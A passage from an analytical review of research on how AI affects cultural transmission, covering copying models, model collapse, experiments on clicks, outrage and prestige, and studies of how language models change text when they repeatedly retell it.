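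The model also assumes that results follow a Gumbel curve, whose long tail makes brilliant results fairly common and so raises the value of spread. If results instead follow a normal distribution with the same averages and standard deviations as in the worked example, the best skill falls by 0.27 a round without AI, rises by 0.50 with complement use and falls by 0.13 with substitute use. Complement use still comes first, but substitute use now does better than no AI.

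The effect of AI also depends on how difficult the skill is. If α is 10 in the original model, skill declines by 2.52 a round without AI. Substitute use slows the decline to 1.26, because halving α and β halves the rate of change in either direction. Complement use slows it further, to 0.89. Once α exceeds about 11.2, substitute use slows the decline more than complement use does. Heavy reliance on AI could therefore help to preserve a craft that people are already losing.

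The model also assumes that learners can find the best person to copy. In an isolated circle of 50 people, skill in the easy craft declines by 0.51 a round without AI. If AI let those people learn from 1,000 others, their skill would grow by 1.24 a round even with substitute use. Zhong and colleagues mention that AI could widen the search this way, but they doubt it would change which of the two uses is better, since both kinds of user would benefit.

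Finally, skill is a single number, so everyone agrees on what counts as better and one person's improvement works for anyone. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) drops this assumption. In its simulation, each scientist's strategy is a list of yes-or-no decisions, and the value of one decision depends on several others. For example, a drug team's choice of software may help only with a certain kind of clinical trial. Scientists change one decision at a time, copy their most successful neighbour or ask an AI system that can advise on only some decisions.

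An AI system that gave everyone the same advice helped only when the part of the problem it advised on was largely independent of the rest and scientists used it in moderation. Otherwise the community settled too early on a mediocre strategy. Choosing at random among several good recommendations helped only with the same kind of problem. Advice fitted to each scientist's other decisions helped in a much wider range of cases. An opening line may likewise work in one writer's posts and fail in another's, so a chatbot that considers the rest of a writer's work could do less harm than one that recommends the same opening to everyone.

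### Less diversity and more novelty

*The Variance Paradox* (Ghafouri, 2025) argues that AI can reduce diversity and still increase novelty. In Ghafouri's account, AI models tend to produce probable text and users accept it with little revision, so work within each field becomes more alike. But standard forms are easier to move between fields. For example, if AI-assisted screenplays all share a three-act structure, a writer can put science-fiction characters into the plot of a Western without losing the audience. Ghafouri predicts a U-shaped path, in which novelty first falls and then recovers as people combine standardized parts.

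He expects the recovery only if people select, judge and rework what AI produces instead of accepting it passively. Too much uniformity would also destroy the elements people need to make new combinations.

The worked example contains a mild version of the paradox. Using AI as a complement narrows the spread of results by 5%, yet the best skill improves faster than without AI. The two papers disagree about heavy standardization. Zhong and colleagues treat it as a lasting drag on improvement, while Ghafouri treats it as a possible foundation for improvement.

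Ghafouri's argument has no equations or data. He says his argument would be wrong if novelty rose at once, or if it fell and never recovered. But he does not say how long the recovery should take, so a defender could describe any decline to date as the first half of the U. In Nguyen and colleagues' formula, with their measure of similarity, D(x) can fall steadily, or rise and then fall, but it cannot fall and then rise. Growing adoption alone would therefore not restore diversity. For diversity to recover, people would have to start making different things with AI.

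### Model collapse

Model collapse, which occurs when AI models train on other models' output, makes models less accurate as well as less varied. Rare material disappears first. Suppose a word appears once in a large body of text, and a developer builds a new text of the same length by drawing words at random, with replacement, from the old one. The word has a 37% chance of vanishing, compared with 5% for a word that appears three times. Once a word is gone, no later copy can restore it. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes an early stage, in which a model loses rare material, and a late stage, in which its output is narrow and no longer resembles the original data.

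Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, trained a simple word-prediction model on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, then trained each new model on text the previous one had produced. After 12 generations, only 20% of the original rare words remained in the training text. When 10% of each generation's text came fresh from the book, 49% survived, and with 30% fresh text, 75% did. Keeping all earlier text preserved every rare word. A calculation that assumed only chance loss, known in cultural evolution as drift, predicted these figures almost exactly.

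Selection can make the loss much worse. In a test with a small pretrained language model, Le kept only the half of each generation's output to which the model assigned the highest probability, a filter that works like conformist copying. Rare-word coverage fell to 5%, compared with 57% when he kept a random half.

Total replacement of human text is a worst case, since developers can keep archives of it. Researchers disagree about how much this helps. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites an argument that accumulating data only delays collapse. Using several AI models may also help. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, divided a fixed amount of text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 small models and retrained them on their pooled output. A single model predicted human text best over the first few rounds, but four models did best over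 ten rounds.

The narrowing in Zhong and colleagues' model happens among the people who use the AI, while the AI itself stays the same. This differs from model collapse, which changes the AI and could happen in a laboratory with no readers. Fresh training data could stop model collapse without affecting the narrowing among users.

However, the two can feed each other. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then writes an article about them herself. A filter that removes AI-written text would keep her article, although its substance came from the AI.

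Le also modelled how people choose between investigating for themselves and asking the AI. In his model, as in Rogers' earlier proof about copying, people switch to whichever option leaves them better off until the two are equally good. If the effort of investigating is equivalent to 30% of the value of a right answer, the AI ends up right 70% of the time, and people are no better off than before it existed. They do much better if they can check its answers easily. For a LinkedIn writer, checking would mean testing the chatbot's advice on her own readers. Le has not tested this part of the model with real users.

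Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, reach a bleaker conclusion. In their model pairs of people produce joint work, and the benefit of AI-assisted work is

a = b − mx,

where b is the benefit of human work, x is the share of people using AI and m is the strength of model collapse. In one of their examples b is 4.5, m is 2, human work costs 2 and AI-assisted work costs 1.5. People adopt AI until half of them use it. Each user then saves 0.5 in effort but makes the joint work worth 1.0 less, and half of that loss falls on the partner. Average welfare drops from 2.50 to 2.25. They prove that welfare always falls when people would have done the work without AI and some still do it unaided afterwards. For work that nobody would otherwise have done, such as routine transcription, AI raises welfare.

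### Deception and audiences that learn

None of these models includes deception. In Henrich's model, a higher z is always better. If marketers measure skill by sales, an invented testimonial that doubles sales counts as skill, and everyone who copies the most successful marketer copies that tactic. The table would then describe how fast marketers get better at deceiving people. Henrich's model also doesn't track formats. A thousand equally skilled writers could all use the same format or each use a different one, so slower growth in the best skill is not evidence that formats are becoming more uniform.

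The audience in these models never learns either, so a given level of skill is worth as much in the hundredth round as in the first. Baumann and colleagues' equation comes closest to including audience learning, because the benefit of AI-assisted work falls as more people use AI. They attribute the fall to retraining, but the same equation could describe readers who grow bored with machine-written posts. In that case, better training data would not restore the benefit, because the change would be in the readers.

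## Experiments on what audiences and feeds favour

Most of the numbers in these models are assumptions, including how much readers favour a format and how quickly they tire of it. Experimenters can measure such quantities by showing similar people different versions of an item and comparing their responses. The results also show what reverse-engineering can exploit, since a format gives a chatbot no advantage unless readers or ranking systems favour it.

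### Which headlines people click

The news site Upworthy was famous for testing headlines on its visitors. Editors commonly had to propose 25 headlines for a story, and the site showed visitors a few of the most promising at random and counted the clicks. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, used 22,743 of these tests to find out whether negative words attract clicks. After they removed tests in which the headline did not vary, 12,448 remained, with 53,699 headlines and 2.8 million clicks.

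The team counted words that a standard dictionary lists as negative, such as "wrong" and "awful", or as positive, such as "love". In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These changes are relative to a small base, so one negative word would raise the average click rate from 1.39% to about 1.42%.

The table shows how much the odds of a click change when each feature increases by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation between headlines. This puts the features on a common scale.

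| Feature of the headline | Change in the odds of a click |
|---|---|
| More negative words | +1.5% |
| More positive words | −0.8% |
| More words of sadness | +0.7% |
| More words of joy | −0.9% |
| More words of fear | −0.7% |
| More words of anger | No clear effect |
| More moral words | −2.4% |
| Greater length | +4.1% |
| Later publication | −27% |

Headline length affected clicks more than negativity did. The team had expected fear and anger words to attract clicks, but fear words reduced clicks and the result for anger was inconclusive. Threatening information may survive well when people retell stories, but fear words did not give these headlines a similar advantage.

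The largest figure by far is for publication date. Robertson and colleagues suggest that Upworthy's style worked best while it was new, as one would expect if readers tire of a format. However, the site randomized headlines, not dates, so a change in who visited could also explain the decline over time.

The effect of a single negative word is too small for an editor to notice. A typical headline in the data drew about 52 clicks. One more negative word would add about one click, while chance alone typically moves the total by about seven. Only someone who pools thousands of tests can detect the pattern, and AI makes this pooling easier. Even if writers copied headlines in proportion to their clicks, a format with a 2.3% advantage in clicks would take about 97 rounds of copying to grow from 10% of headlines to half.

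A technical fault affected part of the archive. Matias (2024), who helped to publish the archive, reports that the cause was probably a cache, which stores copies of web pages to cope with heavy traffic. The cache seems to have sent everyone one version of a headline for a while and then switched to another, so some differences in clicks could reflect the time of day. Aubin Le Quere and Ebersole, in *Correction to the Upworthy Research Archive*, put the number of tests at risk at 7,004, or 22% of the archive. Robertson's team repeated its analysis without those tests and, according to Matias, got nearly identical results.

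Unlike clicking, sharing shows other people something about the person who shares. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* cites research on Twitter debates that found each word that was both moral and emotional was associated with about 20% more retweets. In the Upworthy tests, moral words reduced clicks. The two findings come from different sites and cover different kinds of words, and only the Upworthy tests were randomized. Still, a chatbot that used click data and one that used retweet data might give opposite advice about moral language. They might agree about negativity, since *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* found that people also preferred to share negative articles.

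These tests measured clicks, not belief. They also do not show that deception attracts clicks, because a story described as "heartbreaking" may well fit that description.

### How likes teach people what to post

Ordinary users can learn from likes and shares, as Upworthy's editors learned from test results. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues asked whether this feedback teaches people to express moral outrage. They define outrage as anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived moral violation, together with a reaction such as blaming someone or wanting to punish them. They trained a program on 26,000 tweets to recognize outrage, then ran it on 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. Half of these users had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the US Supreme Court, and half about the forced removal of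 a passenger from a United Airlines plane.

When a user's outraged tweet got twice their usual number of likes and shares (ten instead of five, for example), they expressed 2–3% more outrage the next day they tweeted. The effect was smaller among people who had been tweeting for longer, perhaps because they already knew what their followers rewarded. The analysis adjusted for how much each person tweeted and for feedback on their other tweets, but it can't prove that the likes and shares caused the change.

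Two experiments, each with 120 people, used a simulated version of Twitter. Participants scrolled through 12 tweets from their supposed new network, then chose 30 times between an outraged tweet and a neutral one to post, with an incentive to collect likes. On the first choice, people who had seen nine outraged tweets out of 12 favoured outrage by about 5 to 1. Those who had seen only neutral tweets favoured neutral ones by 1.7 to 1 in one experiment and 1.5 to 1 in the other.

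Likes then gradually changed these habits. When outraged tweets earned more likes, the odds of choosing one rose by about 10% with each choice among people who had started with a neutral feed, and by about 4% among people who had started with an outraged feed and so had less to learn. In the other experiment, neutral tweets earned more likes for people with a neutral feed, and those people learned to post neutral tweets. People learned to post whichever kind of tweet earned more likes, and outrage spreads this way on the real Twitter because it tends to attract more likes and shares there.

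The experiments measured what people chose to post, and Brady and colleagues point out that people may express outrage they do not feel. Readers may not notice when this happens. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, Brady, Luo and colleagues asked Twitter users how outraged they were as they posted. Observers consistently read more outrage into the messages than the users had reported.

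Briefly viewing 12 tweets greatly shifted people's first choice, before they had received any likes. Which posts a feed shows people could therefore matter at least as much as the feedback they get on their own posts.

### What ranking does to perceived norms

Engagement-based algorithms move a post up the feed if people are likely to read it, react to it or share it. William Brady and other psychologists have proposed an explanation of how this distorts learning, called the PRIME account after prestigious, ingroup, moral and emotional information. In their view, people tend to focus on such information because doing so once helped small groups cooperate. Prestigious people usually had skills worth copying, news of one's own group showed whom to work with, and moral and emotional reactions revealed who had broken a rule and how much it mattered.

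A feed that maximizes engagement shows people more of this information because they attend to it, whether or not it helps them learn or cooperate. Readers may then think outrage is normal because they never saw the calm posts, or that a person is prestigious because the algorithm promoted her.

Suppose 20% of a group's posts express outrage, and each draws three times as much engagement as a calm post. If the algorithm fills feeds in proportion to engagement, outrage takes up 0.6/(0.6 + 0.8), or 43%, of what people see. Readers who treat the feed as a fair sample will think outrage is more than twice as common as it is. If they then adjust their own posts to match, the next feed will be 69% outrage.

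*Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* tested part of this account in four preregistered studies with 7,295 participants on a simulated platform. Ranking by engagement over-represented political posts that were moral, emotional and aligned with the reader's side. Participants then overestimated how normal it was to post such content, which partly explained their intention to post more of it themselves. The studies left out the prestige part of PRIME. They measured beliefs about other people's behaviour and intentions to post, so they do not show that ranking changed anyone's political opinions.

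The researchers also tried a bridging algorithm, which favours posts that appeal to people on different sides of a divide. It reduced the moral, emotional and partisan content in feeds, but participants then underestimated how common some of it was. This could happen because the algorithm shows such posts less often than people write them. For example, if 20% of a group's posts were outraged and the algorithm gave them half the weight of calm ones, they would fill only 11% of the feed.

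Ranking also affects anyone who reverse-engineers posts. If the LinkedIn writer collects her fifty examples from her own feed, the patterns the chatbot finds will partly reflect what the algorithm promotes, but the chatbot may present them as what readers like.

### Popularity

Feeds show people how many others liked a post and who wrote it. The number is a cue of popularity, the name may be a cue of prestige, and the two can have different effects. Salganik, Dodds and Watts studied popularity alone in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. Their website, the Music Lab, let 14,341 visitors listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. Others also saw how many times earlier visitors had downloaded each song, but nothing about who those visitors were.

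The researchers divided the visitors who saw download counts into eight "worlds". Each world kept its own count for every song, starting from zero, so the researchers could watch the same market develop eight times. They ran the experiment twice, once with the songs arranged randomly and once with a list that put the most downloaded songs at the top.

In all eight worlds, downloads were more concentrated on a few hits than they were among people who chose independently. A song's success was also harder to predict, because the same song could do well in one world and poorly in another. Ranking the songs by downloads increased both effects. The songs that people liked best when choosing independently rarely did very badly, and the least liked rarely did very well, but almost any other result was possible.

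Popularity therefore reduced variety within each world but made the worlds differ from one another. Similarly, professions with separate readers can each settle on a different format.

The experiment also exposes a problem with studying hits. If a different song would have succeeded in another world, the winner's features are partly an accident. *Leading the Herd Astray* describes a follow-up in which researchers showed 12,207 participants the songs' true popularity in reverse. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. A seller could use the same effect by buying fake downloads, which would be manipulation even if the song were good.

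### Prestige

Jiménez and Mesoudi (2019), in *Prestige-biased social learning*, reviewed experiments on whether people copy prestigious individuals and found mixed support for the idea. In one experiment that supported it, participants designed virtual arrowheads and could see how long other players had looked at each design. They tended to copy the designs that had received the most attention. When the researchers later showed them the players' scores as well, participants still relied on attention about as much as on scores, even though attention had no relation to success in the game.

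Another experiment in the review attached famous or invented names to the same quotations. People liked a quotation about equally whether it was attributed to Vincent van Gogh or to the fictitious Winston Perkins. How much other people had liked the quotation without a name predicted their liking much better than the name did. With art, however, experts appreciated pictures more when they believed they belonged to the Museum of Modern Art in New York, while the museum's name made little difference to laypeople.

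Jiménez and Mesoudi suggest that people use prestige when a task is difficult and matters to them, whereas anyone can easily decide whether a quotation is pleasing. They also note that liking something is different from passing it on. Experiments on retelling have also had conflicting results. In *Prestige does not affect the cultural transmission of novel controversial arguments*, Jiménez and Mesoudi (2020) found no effect of prestige as people passed arguments along a chain. But in *Prestige and content biases together shape the cultural transmission of narratives*, Berl, Samarasinghe and colleagues (2021) varied whether the teller of a creation story had a high- or low-prestige regional accent, and found that prestige had an effect.

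Morgan, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence*, measured how people's reliance on prestige changes with the other information available. They put 800 people into groups of ten and asked them to judge whether there were more blue or yellow dots. In 40 of the 50 rounds, each person also chose a group member to copy. Participants could see how accurate the others had been in recent rounds and how often they had been copied so far, which served as the measure of prestige.

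Prestige counted 3.35 times as much as accuracy when participants saw accuracy from only one round, and 0.40 times as much when they saw ten. The team estimated that someone copied twice as often received nearly seven times as much of the influence that came from prestige. Participants relied on prestige most when it was least informative. With one round of accuracy to go on, the link between being copied and being right was weak and uncertain.

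This experiment does not fully separate being copied often from being popular, because the two are similar. But it suggests that writers will mostly imitate famous accounts when they have little data on which formats work.

Niitsuma, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) also distinguished prestige from reach in *Prestige bias drives the viral spread of content reposted by influencers*, using 520 million reposts from a month of Japanese-language Twitter. They ranked users by how consistently other people had reposted their original posts, then examined whether other people's posts were reposted again after these users shared them. The odds of a further repost were about 1.8 times as high when the reposter ranked in the top 1% as when the reposter ranked in the bottom half. After adjustment for this ranking, a higher follower count was associated with slightly lower odds.

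The comparison controlled for each post's appeal, so influencers' choice of better material probably does not explain the whole difference. But followers were not randomly assigned to influencers, and people who follow influencers may repost more anyway. The researchers also inferred from follower lists who had seen each repost.

Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, directly compared celebrity names with position in the feed. All 13,835 subjects were AI agents running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model. Each agent had an age, a gender and a level of education, and received a feed of 40 real tweets in each of 20 rounds. The researchers counted how often the agents liked, commented on or reposted news, or followed a news account.

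| Change to the feed | News actions per agent per round |
|---|---|
| None | 0.027 |
| Two news posts added | 0.227 |
| Two added under celebrities' names | 0.347 |
| Four added | 0.363 |
| Two added at or near the top | 1.618 |

Celebrity names raised engagement by about half compared with the same number of news posts under their own names. Moving the posts to the top raised it about sevenfold. People would plausibly respond in the same direction, but perhaps not as strongly. A person sees the top of a feed first and may stop scrolling, whereas each agent received all 40 posts at once, so the result may partly reflect how the language model handles the beginning of a long prompt. Li and colleagues compared the effect of adding news with human study results and found a similar pattern, but they did not do this for celebrity names or position.

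### When audiences notice AI

Readers may also penalize content that seems to come from a machine. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025) recruited 680 people in the United States to talk in groups of five on a purpose-built platform. They discussed cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income, for ten minutes per topic. Some groups had no AI, while each of the others had one AI tool: a chat assistant, suggested replies, feedback on drafts, or ideas for starting a conversation.

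All four tools made comments longer and increased the number of "dislike" reactions. With the chat assistant, for example, the average comment length rose from 18.8 words to 28.6. People in groups with the chat assistant or conversation starters rated the comments they read as less informative and lower in quality than people in groups without AI did. Suggested replies, however, increased "love" reactions as well as dislikes, and people rated the replies they received no lower than in groups without AI.

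In groups without AI tools, participants guessed on average that 14% of the others were using them. In groups with the tools, the guesses ranged from 38% to 44%, and many people described the AI's text as generic or robotic. Yet when the chat assistant was available, only 13–16% of comments directly overlapped with what it had written. People mostly used it to look things up or think of something to say. Readers could therefore have been reacting to its influence on ideas and style, or to their suspicion that others were using it.

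An AI label could affect that suspicion. Møller and colleagues recommend labels for text copied straight from an AI tool, but not necessarily for a draft that someone has revised with AI help. They did not test a label in any of their five conditions. To measure its effect, researchers would need to show the same comments with and without a label, using both human and AI text. Otherwise they could not tell whether readers disliked the label or the writing. They would also need to test separately whether the label changes what readers click, share and believe, because a reader could distrust an AI-written argument and still find it convincing.

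The extra dislikes count as resistance only if someone treats them as a bad sign. Wu and colleagues associate AI writing with greater engagement on social media, and many measures of engagement add all reactions together, including dislikes. On such a measure, a comment that fifty people dislike scores higher than one that forty people like, and an optimizer would recommend writing more comments like the first.

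## What AI models keep and lose when they retell content

As cultural attraction theory suggests, a chatbot that edits many people's drafts can make the drafts more alike by changing them all in the same direction. That direction depends on what the model keeps, drops, or changes when it retells a text.

Psychologists study such changes with transmission chains, a laboratory version of the telephone game. One participant reads a text and retells it, the next reads only that version and retells it, and so on. Researchers compare the versions to see which content survived. Frederic Bartlett popularized the method in 1932 with "The War of the Ghosts", a story whose mythological elements were unfamiliar to his English participants. They shortened it and made it more coherent by their own standards, and one turned the ghosts into a tribe called "Ghosts". Once the story reached a conventional form,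 it changed little.

In *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story*, Breithaupt, Otenen and colleagues (2024) ran chains of three retellings on the same 116 stories, once with people and once with an early ChatGPT. In one story, a lonely old man keeps trying to talk politics with his neighbours. They have no interest in his views and tell him they have work to do. ChatGPT cut this story to four sentences, and its second and third versions are nearly the same as its first. In all three, the neighbours decline because of work, so a reader no longer learns that work was an excuse.

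The human retellers changed the plot. The first left out the neighbours. The second added that the couple argued about politics so much that the wife preferred her grandson's company, and the third kept this addition. Across all the stories, about 55–60% of the words and concepts in each human retelling were new, while ChatGPT changed little after its first version. Yet readers' ratings of the stories' emotions stayed stable in both the human and ChatGPT chains.

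### Five experiments on an early ChatGPT

In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) tested whether ChatGPT favours the same kinds of content as people. They took their material from five earlier experiments with human participants and registered their predictions in advance. They asked the 9 January 2023 version of ChatGPT to shorten each story, told it that it could omit information, and then gave it its own summary with the same request. Each experiment had five chains, generally of three steps.

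The effects in the table are estimated differences in the proportion of content that survived. For example, an effect of 0.117 means that the survival rate of the favoured content was about 12 percentage points higher than that of the content in the third column.

| Material | Content ChatGPT favoured | Compared with | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A couple has the husband's boss to dinner | Details that fit gender stereotypes, such as the wife cooking | Details that do not, such as the wife going out for drinks | 0.058 |
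| A girl flies to Australia | Bad events, such as sitting near a man with a cold | Good events, such as a move to business class | 0.117 |
| The same flight | Bad readings of ambiguous events | Other readings | 0.183 |
| A student's life | Social details, such as an affair with a professor | Other details, such as waking up late | 0.321 |
| Reports on consumer products | Threats, such as a shoe strap that can sprain ankles | Other negative or neutral statements | 0.523 |
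| The same reports, without the threats | Negative statements, such as a fabric that may smell | Neutral statements | 0.070 |
| Two creation stories | Negative, social or biologically strange details, such as hairs turning into spiders | All other details | 0.076 |

All the effects go in the same direction as in the human experiments. In one ambiguous event, a man takes an old woman's bag, either to help her or to steal it. ChatGPT mostly interpreted such events negatively.

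The largest effect, in the product reports, could be explained by the accompanying request to help a friend who wanted to buy the product. A sensible adviser would mention sprained ankles first. The story about the flight to Australia is better evidence of a pull towards bad news, because there is no obvious reason to favour the cold over the upgrade when summarizing it.

ChatGPT also differed from people in two ways. It kept gossip better than other social information, whereas people had kept both equally well. It also favoured stereotypical details from the first step, while people had at first favoured details that broke the stereotype. Acerbi and Stubbersfield point out that human biases can arise in attention, memory or communication, but a model's biases can come only from its training. The training text already reflects centuries of people choosing what to repeat.

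Most of the change happened in the first summary, so a single request is enough to produce the bias. However, the evidence is narrow because most of the biases were tested on only one story. Five chains that start from the same story mainly show that ChatGPT treats that story consistently.

The model is also long out of date. Acerbi and Stubbersfield expected later models to share most of these biases, but nobody seems to have repeated the five experiments on a model from 2025 or 2026. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) reports that summaries by a range of models changed the sentiment of the source text in about 22% of cases. That figure alone doesn't show whether the summaries became more negative or more positive.

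### Fifty retellings in a row

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran much longer chains on six models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, two versions of Llama 3 and two Mistral models. They started from 20 texts, which were scientific abstracts, news articles and social media comments. Depending on the chain, the model had to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, write a new text inspired by it, or continue it. They ran five chains of 50 steps for each combination of model, task and starting text, for a total of 1,800 chains.

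Software scored every version for toxicity (rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language), positivity, difficulty and length. The difficulty score estimates how many years of schooling a reader needs.

The team then estimated where each property was heading. For each model and task, they fitted a straight line that predicts a text's final score from its initial score:

final = I + s × initial.

If s is 1 and I is 0, texts end where they began. If s is 0, they all end at I, wherever they began. If s is between 0 and 1, repeating the whole process moves every text towards I/(1 − s), the attractor's position. The attractor's strength is 1 − s.

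For example, suppose I = 0.4 and s = 0.2 for positivity, which runs from −1 to 1. The attractor is at 0.4/0.8, or 0.5, and its strength is 0.8. A gloomy text that starts at −0.6 reaches 0.28 after 50 steps and about 0.46 after 100. With I = 0.1 and s = 0.8, the attractor is also at 0.5, but its strength is 0.2, and the same text reaches only −0.38 after 50 steps.

Every combination of model, task and property had an attractor in this sense, so an attractor's strength is more informative than its existence. Toxicity had the strongest attractors and quickly fell to almost zero. Positivity kept much of its original spread when models rephrased texts, but settled at higher levels when they took inspiration from texts or continued them. On average, GPT-3.5 shortened texts and GPT-4o-mini lengthened them. Because the method uses a straight line, it can identify only one attractor, which cannot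 describe the Llama models' positivity scores because they split into two clusters.

Attraction was strongest when models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it. An instruction to preserve the meaning ties each version to the one before it. A model that continues a text passes on only its continuation, so the original wording is gone by the second step and the model's own tendencies determine most of what follows. Perez and colleagues confirmed the pattern in a further experiment that varied only how much freedom the instruction allowed. In tests on one Llama model, raising the temperature, a setting that makes output more random, strengthened attraction when the model rephrased or took inspiration from a text, but not when it continued one, where it already had plenty of freedom. More randomness at each step therefore did not preserve variety in the long run.

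Post-training partly explains why texts drift towards certain properties when models retell them. The team compared two models with versions of them that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, and found that post-training strengthened the attraction towards low toxicity but weakened the attraction towards a particular level of difficulty. They suggest this is because nearly all raters dislike toxic text, but raters disagree about how difficult a text should be.

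The result after one step did not always predict the result after many. In one task, a Mistral model's first versions were less toxic than those of the smaller Llama model, but after nine steps Llama's versions were much less toxic than Mistral's. First-step results are therefore enough for someone who wants a single rewrite, but a company that passes text through a series of AI agents needs results from later steps.

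### Alarming or bland?

ChatGPT kept the threats and the bad news, while the text in the longer chains became polite and, when the models had some freedom, more cheerful. These results are compatible, because Acerbi and Stubbersfield counted which details survived and Perez and colleagues scored the language. A warning about sprained ankles, for example, counts as a threat but contains no rude words. If a story has ten threatening details and ten pleasant ones, and a summary keeps six of the threatening ones and three of the pleasant ones, threats rise from half of the details to two thirds, even if the summary's language is calm.

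The tasks also differed. A model has to choose which details to keep when it shortens a story, but it can continue a story without repeating any of them. Since the models, starting texts and chain lengths differed as well, the two studies alone cannot show which difference matters most.

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) measured how both content and tone changed when a newer model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, retold a text. They told it to pass the important parts of the text to another AI agent, repeated this 100 times, and then asked it to share the result with a human reader. For one experiment, they wrote five posts about changing jobs, each with a different emotion, and ran 100 of these chains from each post. The table gives the percentage of chains in which another AI model still identified the original emotion as the main one.

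| Original emotion | After 100 steps between AI agents | After the rewrite for a human reader |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 96% | 27% |
| Anger | 94% | 59% |
| Joy | 89% | 92% |
| Hope | 32% | 24% |
| Disgust | 4% | 1% |

Gemini kept the anxiety and anger in posts almost intact through 100 steps of retelling, but a single request to address a person then led it to replace much of both with hope. Emotional intensity fell much earlier. In a separate set of posts, the most excited one dropped from 6.75 to 3.65 on a seven-point scale during the 100 steps. These results may not hold for news or advertising, because there was only one post per emotion and all were on the same subject.

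Other differences between texts also shrank. Ten passages about artificial sweeteners made the same claims in tones ranging from extremely cautious to absolutely certain. After retelling, the gap between the most and least assertive passages fell from 4.8 points to 0.6 on a ten-point scale. Retellings of a news story about library repairs kept only about 9 of its 26 facts and qualifications. Every retelling kept the city's name, but the first dropped half of the hedges. Losing a hedge can mislead readers even when no one intends to deceive them, for example by saying that a cost will increase when the original said it was "likely to increase."

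Gemini also filtered arguments. When four arguments about a policy appeared in the same text, Gemini kept 25% of the key content of those that earlier research suggested would be persuasive, and 14% of the key content of the weaker ones. When each argument appeared in a separate text, this difference nearly disappeared. A model can therefore favour persuasive arguments before any audience has responded to them.

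Ghafouri and Ferrara showed either the original or the final texts to about 200 people in each of five reader experiments. People who read the final version of the library story answered 42% of factual questions correctly, compared with 81% for the original. Readers found the final sweetener texts more credible and were more willing to share them. They found the final emotional posts less genuine and were less inclined to like or react to them. Audiences might therefore welcome this smoothing in science writing but dislike it in personal posts. Support did not measurably change for the library project or, in another experiment, for a controversial campus speaker, so the extra credibility is not evidence that the final texts were more persuasive.

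### Images and captions in a loop

In January 2026 Arend Hintze, Frida Proschinger Åström and Jory Schossau published an experiment based on the telephone game. They linked a program that turns text into images with one that describes images in text, and let the two run without human help. Elgammal (2026), in *Visual elevator music*, describes a run that began with a prime minister poring over strategy documents and trying to win public support for a fragile peace deal as military action approached, and ended with a richly furnished room with no one in it.

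Other starting prompts led to similarly generic scenes, mostly atmospheric cityscapes, grand buildings and pastoral landscapes. This happened no matter how varied the prompts were or how much randomness the researchers allowed. They called the results "visual elevator music", meaning pleasant, polished and empty.

Neither program was being trained during the experiment, so this was not model collapse. Warnings about cultural stagnation usually concern future models trained on AI-made material. Elgammal, a computer scientist who studies creative AI, uses the experiment to argue that the narrowing begins earlier, whenever AI systems summarize, illustrate and regenerate one another's output. He argues that retraining would only amplify it. Much online content already passes through such steps, and he concludes that cultural stagnation is "already happening".

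He concedes that most people never ask an AI to describe and redraw its own pictures, and that people also lose details when they write captions or illustrate texts. The second point weakens his argument more than he admits. A picture of a worried man at a desk cannot show that a peace deal is fragile, so even a perfect caption writer would leave out the deal at the first step. Running the loop with human illustrators and caption writers would show how much of the narrowing is due to AI. People might also drift towards stock scenes, or they might keep inventing things, as Breithaupt's retellers did.

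### From closed loops to public culture

These loops measure how a model itself tends to change content, which is only one influence on public culture. They leave out audience preferences, editors who reject dull versions, and rewards for attracting attention.

A small extension of the copying model shows why this matters. Suppose that writers are 1 + s times as likely to copy an alarming post as a calm one, and that chatbots then turn a fraction m of the alarming posts calm. If m is small enough, the share of alarming posts settles at

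p = 1 − m(1 + s)/s.

If readers' preference for alarming posts (s) is 0.10 and the models' pull away from alarm (m) is 0.05, alarming posts settle at 45% of the total. If m is 0.02, they settle at 78%. In a closed loop s is zero, so alarming posts eventually disappear for any m above zero. At m = 0.05, fewer than 1% of the original alarming posts are still alarming after 100 rounds. A long loop can therefore end in complete uniformity even if the same pull is too weak to overcome readers' preferences outside the laboratory.

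If the model instead favours threats, it reinforces the preference of an audience that likes them. Stubbersfield and Acerbi raised this possibility in *Human-like content biases in Large Language Models*, their evidence to a UK House of Lords committee in September 2023, warning that AI-written text could contribute to broader negativity and an exaggerated sense of threat. Their experiments support the first step of that argument for one model, but did not test the later steps, in which readers absorb the negativity and pass it on. If current models, like Gemini, turn anxiety into hope when they write for people, they could have the opposite effect on tone.

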